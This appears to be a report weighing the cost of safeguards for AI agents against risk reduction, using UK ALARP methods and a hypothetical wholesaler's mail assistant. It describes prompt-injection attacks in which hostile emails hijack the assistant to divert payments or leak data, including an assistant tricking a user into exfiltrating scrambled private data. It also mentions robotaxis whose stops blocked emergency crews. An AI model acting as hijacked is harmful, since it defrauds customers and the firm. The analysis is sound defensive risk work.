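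Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. This objection is strong when an attacker can try thousands of times for free or when a single success would be catastrophic, but it sets too strict a standard for a wholesaler that receives about a hundred mostly crude hostile emails a year. A filter that stops nine in ten of those attacks removes roughly nine-tenths of the expected loss from them, unless the fraudsters respond by sending more. Because one attack in ten still gets through, the firm should watch its logs for repeated attempts from the same source and block the sender well before the tenth attempt.

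### Harm that gets past both

Ordinary invoice fraud can pass through a filter and a quarantine because a fraudster who writes "our bank details have changed" needs no prompt injection. One email that Das and colleagues used to train the CommandSans filter asks a person to pay money into the sender's bank account. They deliberately trained it to leave that request alone, because the request is addressed to a human and real emails contain many such requests.

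A quarantine also does little to stop an agent from overstepping when no attacker is involved, such as by paying an invoice twice. Having the plan in writing helps somewhat, because a program like CaMeLoT could reject any plan that makes a payment without first checking for an earlier one, but only if someone has written that rule.

False content is a particular problem for the summariser. A hostile document can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the controller will then deliver. The vendor's second model would add very little, because the summariser can't send or change anything and is already close to being a quarantined model. Hostile text can also manipulate the reader. Willison imagines an assistant that scrambles private data into a meaningless-looking string and tells the user to paste it into a website to see a funny picture.

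Finally, a system like CaMeL asks the user when its policy can't decide, so some attacks become approval requests. People tend to approve them out of habit, so many of those attacks would probably still succeed. Before buying a quarantine, the wholesaler should run its policies over a month of old email and count the requests. If there are dozens a day, it should have the system refuse the unclear cases and leave those emails for staff to answer.

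## Comparing cost with risk reduction

The vendor would charge the wholesaler £20,000 a year for a quarantine, and the firm would also have to pay for extra computing and for every task that the quarantined assistant fails. Whether the total is too much depends on how much harm the quarantine would prevent. HSE designed its method for comparing the two with deaths and injuries in mind, but the arithmetic works for any harm that someone can put a price on.

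### HSE's ratio

The duty-holder expresses both sides in pounds a year and divides one by the other. A safeguard is not reasonably practicable if

*annual cost* / *annual benefit* > *disproportion factor*

The benefit is the value of the harm the safeguard prevents. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit allowed before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. A factor of 1 means spending up to £1 to prevent £1 of harm, and a factor of 3 means spending up to £3.

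HSE has no formula for the factor and expects a judgement in each case, but it reports some rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. They come from the 1980s public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested them there, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors.

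Later guidance has mostly stayed within Locke's range. In a circular it has since withdrawn, HSE told its inspectors of major industrial hazards to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to those of everyday life, and at least 10 for risks bordering on unacceptable. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recommends 10 to any company that hasn't set its own. These sources are weak support for a number that can change the answer tenfold, and an owner who wants a particular answer can probably find a factor that gives it.

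UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. At the values HSE then used (£1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one), the harm would total £32.8 million. Analysts expect such an explosion once in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years, so eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. If the company must spend up to 10 times the value of the risk reduction, it might have to spend up to about £82,000.

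That is a small amount to spend on preventing an accident that would kill 20 people, and it depends on the estimate of one in 100,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the company should have been willing to spend £8.2 million. This is a good reason for HSE's rule that the calculation can't decide an ALARP case alone. The company also can't use it to excuse a breach of a specific legal duty, an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. ONR treats the test mainly as a reasoned argument, in which the duty-holder explains what more it could do and why it shouldn't have to.

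### What belongs on each side

The duty-holder may count the cost of installing and running the safeguard, training staff, and any business it loses as a result, but it must subtract any savings. UKOPA's checklist excludes "gold plating", meaning extras that the safeguard doesn't need. The duty-holder also can't count costs to other people, although it must count the benefits to everyone. ONR ignores whether a firm can afford the safeguard, so under its approach a bad year of trading wouldn't excuse the wholesaler.

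Delayed output should not be counted as if it were lost. If an oil platform stops for repairs, the oil is still in the ground, so the operator may count the cost of selling it later but not its full value. Similarly, if the mail assistant goes offline for a week and staff clear the backlog afterwards, the wholesaler can count their overtime but not the value of every order in the queue. If the vendor could do the work when the wholesaler is replacing the assistant's model anyway, the wholesaler should estimate the cost of doing it then.

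HSE also discounts the future, so a pound next year counts for slightly less than a pound today. It uses 3.5% a year for costs, and effectively 1.5% for health and safety benefits because people value safety more as living standards rise. After 30 years, £1 of cost counts as 36p and £1 of prevented injury as 64p. HSE then adds up the costs and the benefits separately over the life of the safeguard and divides each total by the number of years. The wholesaler's losses are in money rather than injuries, so 3.5% seems right for both sides. Over three years that lowers a steady annual payment by about 3%, so the calculation below leaves out discounting.

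### Quarantining the mail assistant

All the figures here are invented, although the benchmark results guided two of them. The assistant does 200,000 tasks a year.

| Annual cost of the quarantine | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | 18p more for each task, if tokens now cost 10p and use rises 2.8 times | £36,000 |
| Tasks redone by hand | 7% of tasks, or 14,000, at £10 each | £140,000 |
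| Engineering | £20,000 for the vendor and £30,000 for writing plans and policies | £50,000 |
| Total | | £226,000 |

The vendor's price is less than a tenth of the total cost. Most of the cost comes from failed tasks and won't appear on any invoice.

Suppose the quarantine removes 90% of the risk from attacks. Without the quarantine, the expected loss is £300,000 a year if 2% of attacks succeed, £150,000 if 1% succeed and £75,000 if 0.5% succeed. The summariser's expected loss without it is £100 a year.

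| Agent and attack success rate | Harm prevented a year | Cost over benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 or 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant, 2% | £270,000 | 0.84 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Mail assistant, 1% | £135,000 | 1.67 | May refuse | Adopt | Adopt |
| Mail assistant, 0.5% | £67,500 | 3.35 | May refuse | May refuse | Adopt |
| Summariser, 2% | £90 | About 2,500 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

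The summariser's ratio is based on its quarantine costing as much as the mail assistant's. But the summariser writes only 10,000 summaries a year, so it would need fewer tokens and fail fewer tasks. That lowers the cost to £58,800 and the ratio to about 650. The wholesaler can still refuse the quarantine, because the ratio is above every factor that has been proposed.

For the mail assistant, a factor of 2 is probably the best fit. The people at risk are mostly customers and suppliers, who would lose money rather than their lives. HSE's factor of 10 is for high risks to the public, and these rules of thumb were about physical harm. With a factor of 2, the decision changes at an attack success rate of about 0.84%. If the wholesaler ran about 360 test attacks and none succeeded, the upper limit on its own rate would be below that, so testing could save it a lot of money.

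### How firm is the answer?

HSE expects a duty-holder to vary its assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially if it is trying to show that a safeguard isn't reasonably practicable. Apart from the success rate, the obvious assumption to vary is how many tasks the quarantine spoils. An engineer who tests the assistant's plans on old email might reduce failures to 2%. If the assistant lost as large a share of its tasks as GPT-5.5 did on AgentDojo, the failure rate would be 13%.

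| Attack success rate | Ratio if 2% of tasks fail | Ratio if 7% fail | Ratio if 13% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| 0.5% | 1.87 | 3.35 | 5.13 |

A factor of 2 changes the answer in two of the three rows, so the wholesaler should run a trial on a few weeks of old email before deciding whether to sign.

The ratio also depends on how long the firm uses the assistant. Suppose the £30,000 a year for plans and policies is a £90,000 upfront cost spread over three years. If the firm replaces the assistant after one year and can't reuse that work, the annual cost rises to £286,000, and the ratio at a 2% success rate rises from 0.84 to 1.06.

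Under UKOPA's checklist, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor isn't compelling evidence against the safeguard, unless the duty-holder has already used the most cautious value. At an attack success rate of 0.5%, the ratio of 3.35 is only 1.7 times the disproportion factor of 2. The case for refusing the safeguard is therefore weak if 0.5% is the wholesaler's best guess, but much stronger if it is the upper limit from 600 test attacks with no successes, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

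### Quarantining only the risky tasks

Most of the assistant's tasks couldn't do much harm even if an attacker controlled them. Suppose 5% of tasks carry 80% of the risk. These might be payments to new or changed accounts and anything that opens customers' bank details. If the firm quarantines only those 10,000 tasks, tokens cost £1,800 and redoing tasks costs £7,000. Engineering still costs £50,000, so the total is £58,800.

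| Attack success rate | Ratio, all tasks | Ratio, riskiest 5% | Ratio for extending from 5% to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.84 | 0.27 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 1.67 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| 0.5% | 3.35 | 1.09 | 12.4 |

At 0.5%, a firm using a factor of 2 would not have to quarantine every task, only the risky ones. ONR expects this kind of reasoning and tells its inspectors to look for partial measures where the full measure isn't reasonably practicable.

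The last column shows a problem with HSE's method. At a success rate of 1%, the full quarantine passes with a ratio of 1.67, although extending it beyond the risky tasks costs £167,200 and prevents only £27,000 of harm. In a circular it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to compare every option with the same starting point, and not to accept a less protective option because it was much cheaper. Under this approach, the firm would have to quarantine everything. An economist would stop at 5%, which seems right for financial losses, because the firm could prevent more harm by spending the £167,200 on something else.

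By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost if it applies to one action in a thousand. This helps to answer the standard objection that a developer who pays for expensive safeguards will lose customers to one who doesn't. The objection is strong if the safeguards apply to every action. Small firms benefit less than large ones from applying them selectively, because engineering costs don't shrink with the number of tasks. Engineering makes up 85% of the wholesaler's £58,800 cost.

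Selection works only if the firm can tell in advance which tasks are risky. In *Edwards*, the Coal Board could have assessed each roadway separately, but it might still have missed the hidden defect that caused the fall. An email assistant that picks out suspicious-looking emails has a similar problem, because a good attack looks like an ordinary email.

The wholesaler should instead choose which tasks to quarantine based on what each task can do. Ordinary software would send every unusual payment and every request for bank details to the quarantined version, and the unprotected version wouldn't have access to the tools for handling them. If it did, an attacker could target the unprotected version, and the remaining 95% of tasks would soon carry much more than 20% of the risk.

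### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, negligence and Gordon–Loeb

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of 1, so it supports the full quarantine only at a 2% success rate. Learned Hand's formula for negligence gives the same three answers, because the quarantine's cost of £226,000 is less than the expected loss of £300,000 in that case but more than the expected losses of £150,000 and £75,000 in the other two.

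Computer security has a stricter rule. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland modelled how much a firm should spend to protect its information. They found that, for two broad families of safeguard, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss if the firm spends nothing, and suppose each extra pound removes the same small proportion, *k*, of whatever loss remains. If the firm spends *z*, the spending and the remaining loss together come to

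*z* + *E*e^(−*kz*)

This is lowest when the last pound prevents exactly one pound of loss, or *kE*e^(−*kz*) = 1. Solving for *z* and dividing by *E* gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

*z*/*E* = ln(*kE*)/(*kE*)

The right-hand side is never more than 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of *kE*. Spending on weak safeguards isn't worth much, and the firm doesn't need to spend much on strong ones.

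Under this rule, the wholesaler could spend at most about £110,000, £55,000 or £28,000 at the three success rates. It would have to reject the full quarantine even at the 2% success rate, where the quarantine prevents £44,000 more harm than it costs. The rule fails here because it assumes that a slightly smaller budget buys slightly less protection. A firm that spends £45,000 on £50,000 of engineering has an unfinished quarantine, which protects nothing. An all-or-nothing safeguard that removes 90% of the risk is worth buying at any price up to 90% of the expected loss. The 37% rule is better suited to something like log review, where reviewers find a little less in each additional hour.

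Gordon and Loeb's original model also counts only the firm's own losses. A third of the mail assistant's expected loss falls on customers, so the spending limit at a 2% success rate would drop from £110,000 to about £74,000, and customers would bear the risk the firm chose not to reduce. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added outsiders' losses in 2015, but a firm has no commercial reason to use that version unless it is made to pay for those losses.

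### Can a factor above 1 be justified?

Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) tried to resolve the conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *ALARP—What does it really mean?* Under gross disproportion, a firm may have to pay for safety improvements that ordinary analysis would reject. For example, at a 1% success rate and a factor of 2, the wholesaler has to spend £226,000 to prevent £135,000 of harm, leaving the wholesaler and its customers £91,000 worse off in total.

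One way to reconcile the two is to treat the factor as a correction for something the estimated benefit leaves out. For example, the wholesaler may well have underestimated the risk from attackers. If the true benefit is twice the estimate, applying a factor of 2 gives the same result as ordinary cost-benefit analysis using the true benefit. But an owner who has already used cautious estimates throughout would be making the same correction twice. At least for a risk like the mail assistant's, it would be clearer to use either best estimates with a factor or cautious estimates without one.

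Another justification is fairness. The wholesaler gets the savings from its assistant, while a customer whose bank details leak gets very little. It is reasonable to make the firm spend more than £1 to avoid imposing £1 of harm on someone who never agreed to the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't take this into account, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who they belong to. On this view, better estimates won't resolve the disagreement between the two methods.

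The fairness argument also affects how the firm should calculate the ratio. HSE subtracts the damage that the duty-holder itself avoids from the cost before applying the factor. At a 1% success rate, the quarantine would save the firm £90,000 and its customers £45,000. The net cost is then £136,000, which is 3.02 times the customers' £45,000, rather than the earlier ratio of 1.67. With a factor of 2, the firm could then refuse the quarantine. UKOPA's checklist notes that some duty-holders count their own savings as benefits instead, as the earlier table does, and that this favours the safeguard. HSE's method makes more sense for a firm that is risking mostly its own money.

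*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) objects to gross disproportion on practical grounds. The Taskforce found that most ALARP arguments in the nuclear industry involve no cost-benefit analysis, and that companies often add a safeguard because arguing with the regulator would be more trouble. Its examples include expensive ventilation filters on a reactor design that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Filters like these would probably fail a cost-benefit test even with a disproportion factor of 10, so this is more an argument for doing the analysis than for using a particular factor.

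### Mistakes that change the answer

The calculation so far wrongly assumes that the quarantine is the wholesaler's only protection, a mistake a real firm could easily make. The firm should already have adopted the much cheaper check on bank accounts. Suppose that check costs £500 a year in phone calls and stops 90% of the losses from diverted payments. A successful attack then costs £60,000 instead of £150,000, and most of the remaining loss comes from leaked customer details. The quarantine therefore prevents less loss for the same cost.

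| Attack success rate | All tasks, no account check | All tasks, after the check | Riskiest 5%, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.84 | 2.09 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 1.67 | 4.19 | 1.36 |
| 0.5% | 3.35 | 8.37 | 2.72 |

(The last column assumes that the riskiest 5% of tasks still carry 80% of the risk that remains.)

With a factor of 2, the wholesaler can now refuse the full quarantine at all three rates. It should still quarantine the risky tasks unless its success rate is close to 0.5%.

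Costing safeguards as a bundle hides how much each one contributes. If the vendor sold the quarantine and the account check together, the package's ratio of cost to risk reduction would be 0.79 at a 2% success rate. It would look like good value, although the check prevents most of the harm. At 0.5% the ratio would be 3.15, and a firm that refused the package would also lose a check that prevents £45,000 of harm for £500. The firm should ask for separate prices and consider the cheapest effective safeguard first.

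Counting only the firm's own loss has the opposite effect. Without the account check, leaving out customers' losses raises the ratio at a 1% success rate from 1.67 to 2.51. With a factor of 2, the wholesaler would then refuse a quarantine that it should buy when customers' losses are counted. HSE's treatment of the firm's savings gives an even higher ratio, but it still counts customers' losses.

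### Counting what a blocked agent would have done

People who assess safeguards often forget the cost of delaying an agent. Suppose the mail assistant saves £20,000 of staff time a month, and building the quarantine delays its launch by six months. The delay loses the firm £120,000, or £40,000 a year over three years. Before the account check, that raises the ratio at a 1% success rate from 1.67 to 1.97, just below a factor of 2. The quarantine would also cost £226,000 a year to protect an assistant that saves £240,000, so the firm might reasonably go back to having clerks answer the email. Quarantining only the risky tasks would leave the firm with about £181,000 of the saving.

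The clerks would make mistakes too, and fraudsters were sending them false invoices long before anyone used an AI agent. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes HSE staff, compares the risk of using a model with the risk of existing practice. It defines each risk as the average cost of the outputs across all the situations that might arise, with benefits counted as negative costs.

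Their example is inspecting X-ray images of welds. A human inspector costs £350 an image, and they assume the inspector is never wrong. They admit this is unrealistic, but it sets the hardest standard for the AI model. They compare having the inspector check every image with letting the model decide alone, and with a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the images where the model reports a crack or an incomplete weld, the two most dangerous defects.

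In a test on 246 images, the model classified two of 64 cracked welds and seven of 45 porous ones as sound. It recognised all 60 incomplete welds, but Di Francesco and colleagues' statistical method still gives about a 1.6% chance that it would classify the next one as sound. On their figures, a failure costs about £97,500 on average, so the expected loss from that chance is roughly £1,500 for each incomplete weld, over four times the price of an inspection.

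The best choice depends on how many welds are sound. The hybrid would be cheapest when more than 87.2% of welds were sound if every defect were a crack, or more than 82.4% if every defect were porosity. With fewer sound welds, the firm should pay for the inspector every time. As with the quarantine, an expensive check is worth more when the firm can use it only where it is likely to matter.

Despite the paper's title, Di Francesco and colleagues choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. A duty-holder who follows HSE would sometimes have to choose a safer option than the one their method selects. Their comparison with existing practice is still right for the wholesaler. If clerks would lose £50,000 a year to invoice fraud, switching off an assistant that loses £75,000 prevents only £25,000 of harm and costs the firm £240,000 in staff time.

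## Risks too severe or too uncertain to weigh against cost

So far in this report, the wholesaler has been able to keep any risk that would cost too much to reduce. HSE doesn't allow this for the most serious risks. Its tolerability framework sorts risks into three bands, and cost doesn't justify going without a safeguard against a risk in the top band.

### Three bands of risk

An activity in the unacceptable band has to stop, whatever its benefits, unless the duty-holder can reduce the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue. A rescue crew may briefly take risks that would be unacceptable in a factory. In the tolerable band, people put up with a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, and the duty-holder must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. Broadly acceptable risks resemble those that people ignore in daily life. The Health and Safety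 Executive usually asks for nothing more to reduce them, though the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

| Band | Worker's yearly risk of death | Public's yearly risk of death | What the duty-holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Keep the risk ALARP |
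| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

For major industrial sites, HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. That figure is based on the risk from the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. All these limits are guidelines, and most industries stay well inside them. In 1999/2000, for example, a British construction worker's risk of death was about 1 in 21,000.

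A cost-benefit test without an upper limit on risk would leave some people with very little protection. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so removing one worker's 1-in-500 yearly risk of death was worth £2,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the test alone would let an employer refuse any safeguard that cost more than £6,000 a year. But a risk of 1 in 500 is above the limit, so the employer has to reduce it or stop the work. The limit is based on fairness, because it gives everyone a minimum level of protection that others can't trade away for their own benefit.

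These numbers apply only to the risk of death, but an AI agent can create a risk that high. Suppose a customer's cleaner asks the wholesaler's mail assistant 20 questions a year about mixing chemicals. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in 100 of those wrong answers leads to the cleaner's death, the cleaner's risk of death is 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit for the public. The wholesaler would have to reduce that risk or stop the assistant from answering such questions.

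An owner can set a similar limit for money. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. At its usual 40 payments a day, a hijacked mail assistant could send out £200,000 daily. If losing £400,000 would bankrupt the wholesaler, the assistant could cause that loss in one unwatched weekend. The firm should cap the assistant's payments even if the cap looks like poor value when losses are averaged over many years, because a single loss in the first year could bankrupt the firm.

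### Does AI have an upper limit?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit an AI developer could set. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before it needs more safeguards. The large laboratories' frameworks mostly use capability thresholds.

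Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about than capability thresholds are. They can also measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so that a developer doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting the other. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Capability thresholds often ignore the likelihood of harm, so they can be too strict when, for instance, the people who might misuse a model can't get access to it.

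The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few relevant incidents, and the information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. The developer would trace how a capability could lead to harm, then estimate the level of capability at which the harm would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because people outside the company bear much of the risk.

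A risk limit needs a clear scope. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Without a combined limit, an AI developer could raise its total allowance by dividing one risk into several categories.

Other industries' limits vary too much to provide an obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that allows a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, even a 1 in a billion chance of such an accident is too high. The Dutch nuclear regulator is especially averse to large accidents, and requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times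 less likely.

Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a capability threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards. Developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires, which should allow for tests that miss a capability and safeguards that users get around. There is also no agreed way to add up a model's risks, so one could stay within every separate limit and still be too dangerous overall.

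Another problem is the growing practice of judging a model by its "marginal risk", or how much risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model and each new model is allowed to add 10%, the total risk more than doubles after eight releases. A fixed upper limit on total risk would prevent this. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if each company's baseline includes the models it expects its rivals to release, all of them can use one another's recklessness as an excuse.

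At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. No major developer or AI regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on the likelihood of harm as a result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, still describes the thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". It argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), from October, also describes the main company frameworks as based on capabilities.

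Some developers have defined part of a numerical risk limit. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one framework that included numerical risk scores but no cutoff for unacceptable risk. The EU's Code lets developers express a risk estimate as a percentage chance of a loss in euros, but leaves them to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

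### Too strict and too lax

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) suggests that ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", might be too strict or too lax for new technology, or both. It can be too strict because developers must keep reducing an already reasonable risk whenever practicable. It can be too lax because it may allow a high risk when no workable safeguard exists.

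The second complaint is more serious. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent read outside email and change prescriptions. No safeguard completely prevents prompt injection, and any further safeguard might make the agent useless. The hospital could then argue that the remaining risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even though a malicious email might still cause the agent to make a fatal change to a prescription. British courts have accepted a similar argument for a much rarer danger, the undetectable roof defect in *Marshall*.

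The best reply is the upper limit in HSE's framework, since keeping a risk ALARP is enough only if the risk is below that limit. If HSE can't find a safeguard that it is confident would work in practice, it treats the activity as unacceptable and considers a ban. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because the chemical causes cancer and exposure is very hard to control. By the same reasoning, the hospital would have to take away the agent's access to prescriptions.

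But HSE adopted its limits as a matter of policy, and they cover only risks of death. A firm that borrows ALARP for other harms has to set its own upper limit, or the objection still applies.

The complaint about strictness is weaker, because the test of gross disproportion does not require safeguards that are very poor value. The complaint has some merit when a new technology replaces something more dangerous. If a self-driving car is already safer than a human driver, each extra month spent refining it before release leaves more people in human-driven cars.

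Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints to satisfy, as well as a total risk to reduce. Their hypothetical example is vehicles that halve road deaths overall but double pedestrian deaths. A narrow view of safety has already caused problems in San Francisco, where some robotaxis stopped when they couldn't proceed safely. Stopping avoided a crash but could block emergency crews, and the fire department reported 74 cases of interference.

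A wholesaler could face a similar problem if its mail assistant reduced total fraud but shifted the losses from the firm to its customers. The firm could add a rule that the assistant must never email anyone's bank details. An engineer can test whether the assistant follows this rule without estimating how often attacks occur, and savings elsewhere would not justify breaking it.

### How much to spend on a 1% risk

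In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that society should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe, even if one is unlikely. He notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works.

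Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In the economic model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion, is worthwhile in most scenarios, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. It exceeded 20% in some scenarios but was zero in about a third, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work.

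One objection to weighing such risks against cost is that the answer depends largely on a guessed probability. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $3.4 billion, while one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million. No test of an AI model can show which of these estimates is right for a given safeguard, so people can choose the one that supports the decision they already want.

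This is less of a problem for Jones's conclusion about total spending. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same arithmetic would still support spending about $170 billion a year, provided the money removed the risk. But researchers may not know how to spend that much usefully. The argument is therefore a good reason to fund more safety research, but it is little help in deciding whether a laboratory needs another sandbox.

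Delaying AI also leads to more deaths if AI would have saved lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones finds that large gains in life expectancy can justify accepting much more risk from rapid AI progress. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI could cut that by a tenth, delaying it for 11 years would lead to about as many deaths as a 1% chance of extinction does on average. This comparison leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. It also applies only to safety measures that slow AI down. Jones suggests funding research through a tax on the chips used for AI, which might cause little delay.

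### Deciding without reliable numbers

When an owner can't estimate a risk, it can at least choose a deployment it can undo. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release and restricted access as options for AI models, and developers can halt or recall a deployment if the risk proves unacceptable. The wholesaler could hold the mail assistant's payments overnight so a clerk can cancel them in the morning. But switching off an agent doesn't reverse everything it has done. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list, and after a year the firm may have no staff left who know how to handle the email.

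Starting with few permissions limits the damage even if the owner has badly misjudged the chance of an attack. It also delays some of the agent's benefits, and a good record with few permissions can be misleading. A fraudster has little reason to attack an assistant that can pay only £50, so after a year without attacks at that limit, the wholesaler still knows very little about what would happen at £5,000. The firm should raise the limit in steps and repeat its tests before each increase.

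Cautious estimates prevent assessors from treating a risk as low just because they know little about it. As the likelihood of an event becomes less certain, HSE puts more emphasis on its consequences, and in the extreme case assumes that it will happen. When assessing radiation from a nuclear site, for example, assessors may base their estimate on a hypothetical child who never leaves the nearest house. But HSE also warns that worst-case assumptions can systematically exaggerate risk and lead to disproportionate costs. For example, doubling the estimates for the number of attacks, their success rate and the loss from each makes the expected loss eight times as large.

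In robust decision making, a method used in climate planning, planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one worst case, and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them. Once the wholesaler checks bank accounts, quarantining only the riskiest tasks passes the cost test at two of the three attack success rates, while quarantining every task passes at none. The partial quarantine is therefore the safer choice if the firm doesn't know which rate is right. The method still depends on planners thinking of the right futures to test.

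Another approach is to work backwards from the cost to a break-even probability. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. With a disproportion factor of *F*, the owner should adopt it if the yearly probability of the loss is above

*C* / (*F* × *r* × *L*)

For example, the wholesaler could spend £10,000 a year on a safeguard that halves the risk of a £2 million data leak. With a factor of 2, the break-even probability is 0.5% a year, or one leak in 200 years. Few firms could be confident that a new agent would leak less often than that, so the wholesaler should probably buy the safeguard. Judging whether the risk is above the break-even probability is easier than estimating the risk itself, but this method doesn't work for extreme losses. If a $10 million safeguard would eliminate a risk to every American life, the break-even probability with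 a factor of 1 is about 1 in 340 million a year, and nobody can judge whether the true risk is above or below that.

If the worst plausible loss is more than the owner or the public could bear, and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the owner shouldn't deploy the agent. This rule doesn't need a precise probability, but it would forbid almost everything if any imaginable catastrophe counted. HSE expects duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and the same limit is sensible here. Refusing to deploy also gives up the agent's benefits and may leave the work to a competitor with a less careful agent. An owner can often keep most of the benefits by withholding only the dangerous permission. The wholesaler could withhold the bank login from its mail assistant and still let it answer questions about deliveries.

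## Writing, examining and updating the safety case

After the wholesaler chooses its safeguards, it still has to convince people who took no part in the decision, such as an inspector, an insurer or its own board. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that they can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

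### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that a system has some property, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use these definitions in the templates they wrote for Britain's defence laboratory. A safety case also needs a context, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds. If 300 test emails all fail to hijack the mail assistant, that result is evidence, and the argument has to include reasons why those emails resemble the ones fraudsters will send next year.

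"The mail assistant is safe enough" is too vague to test, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. One is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). To support it, the duty-holder shows that it has identified the hazards, met accepted good practice and listed the further options, and that the cost of each option it rejected would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty-holder must argue separately that the risk is below any upper limit, because comparing costs can't establish that.

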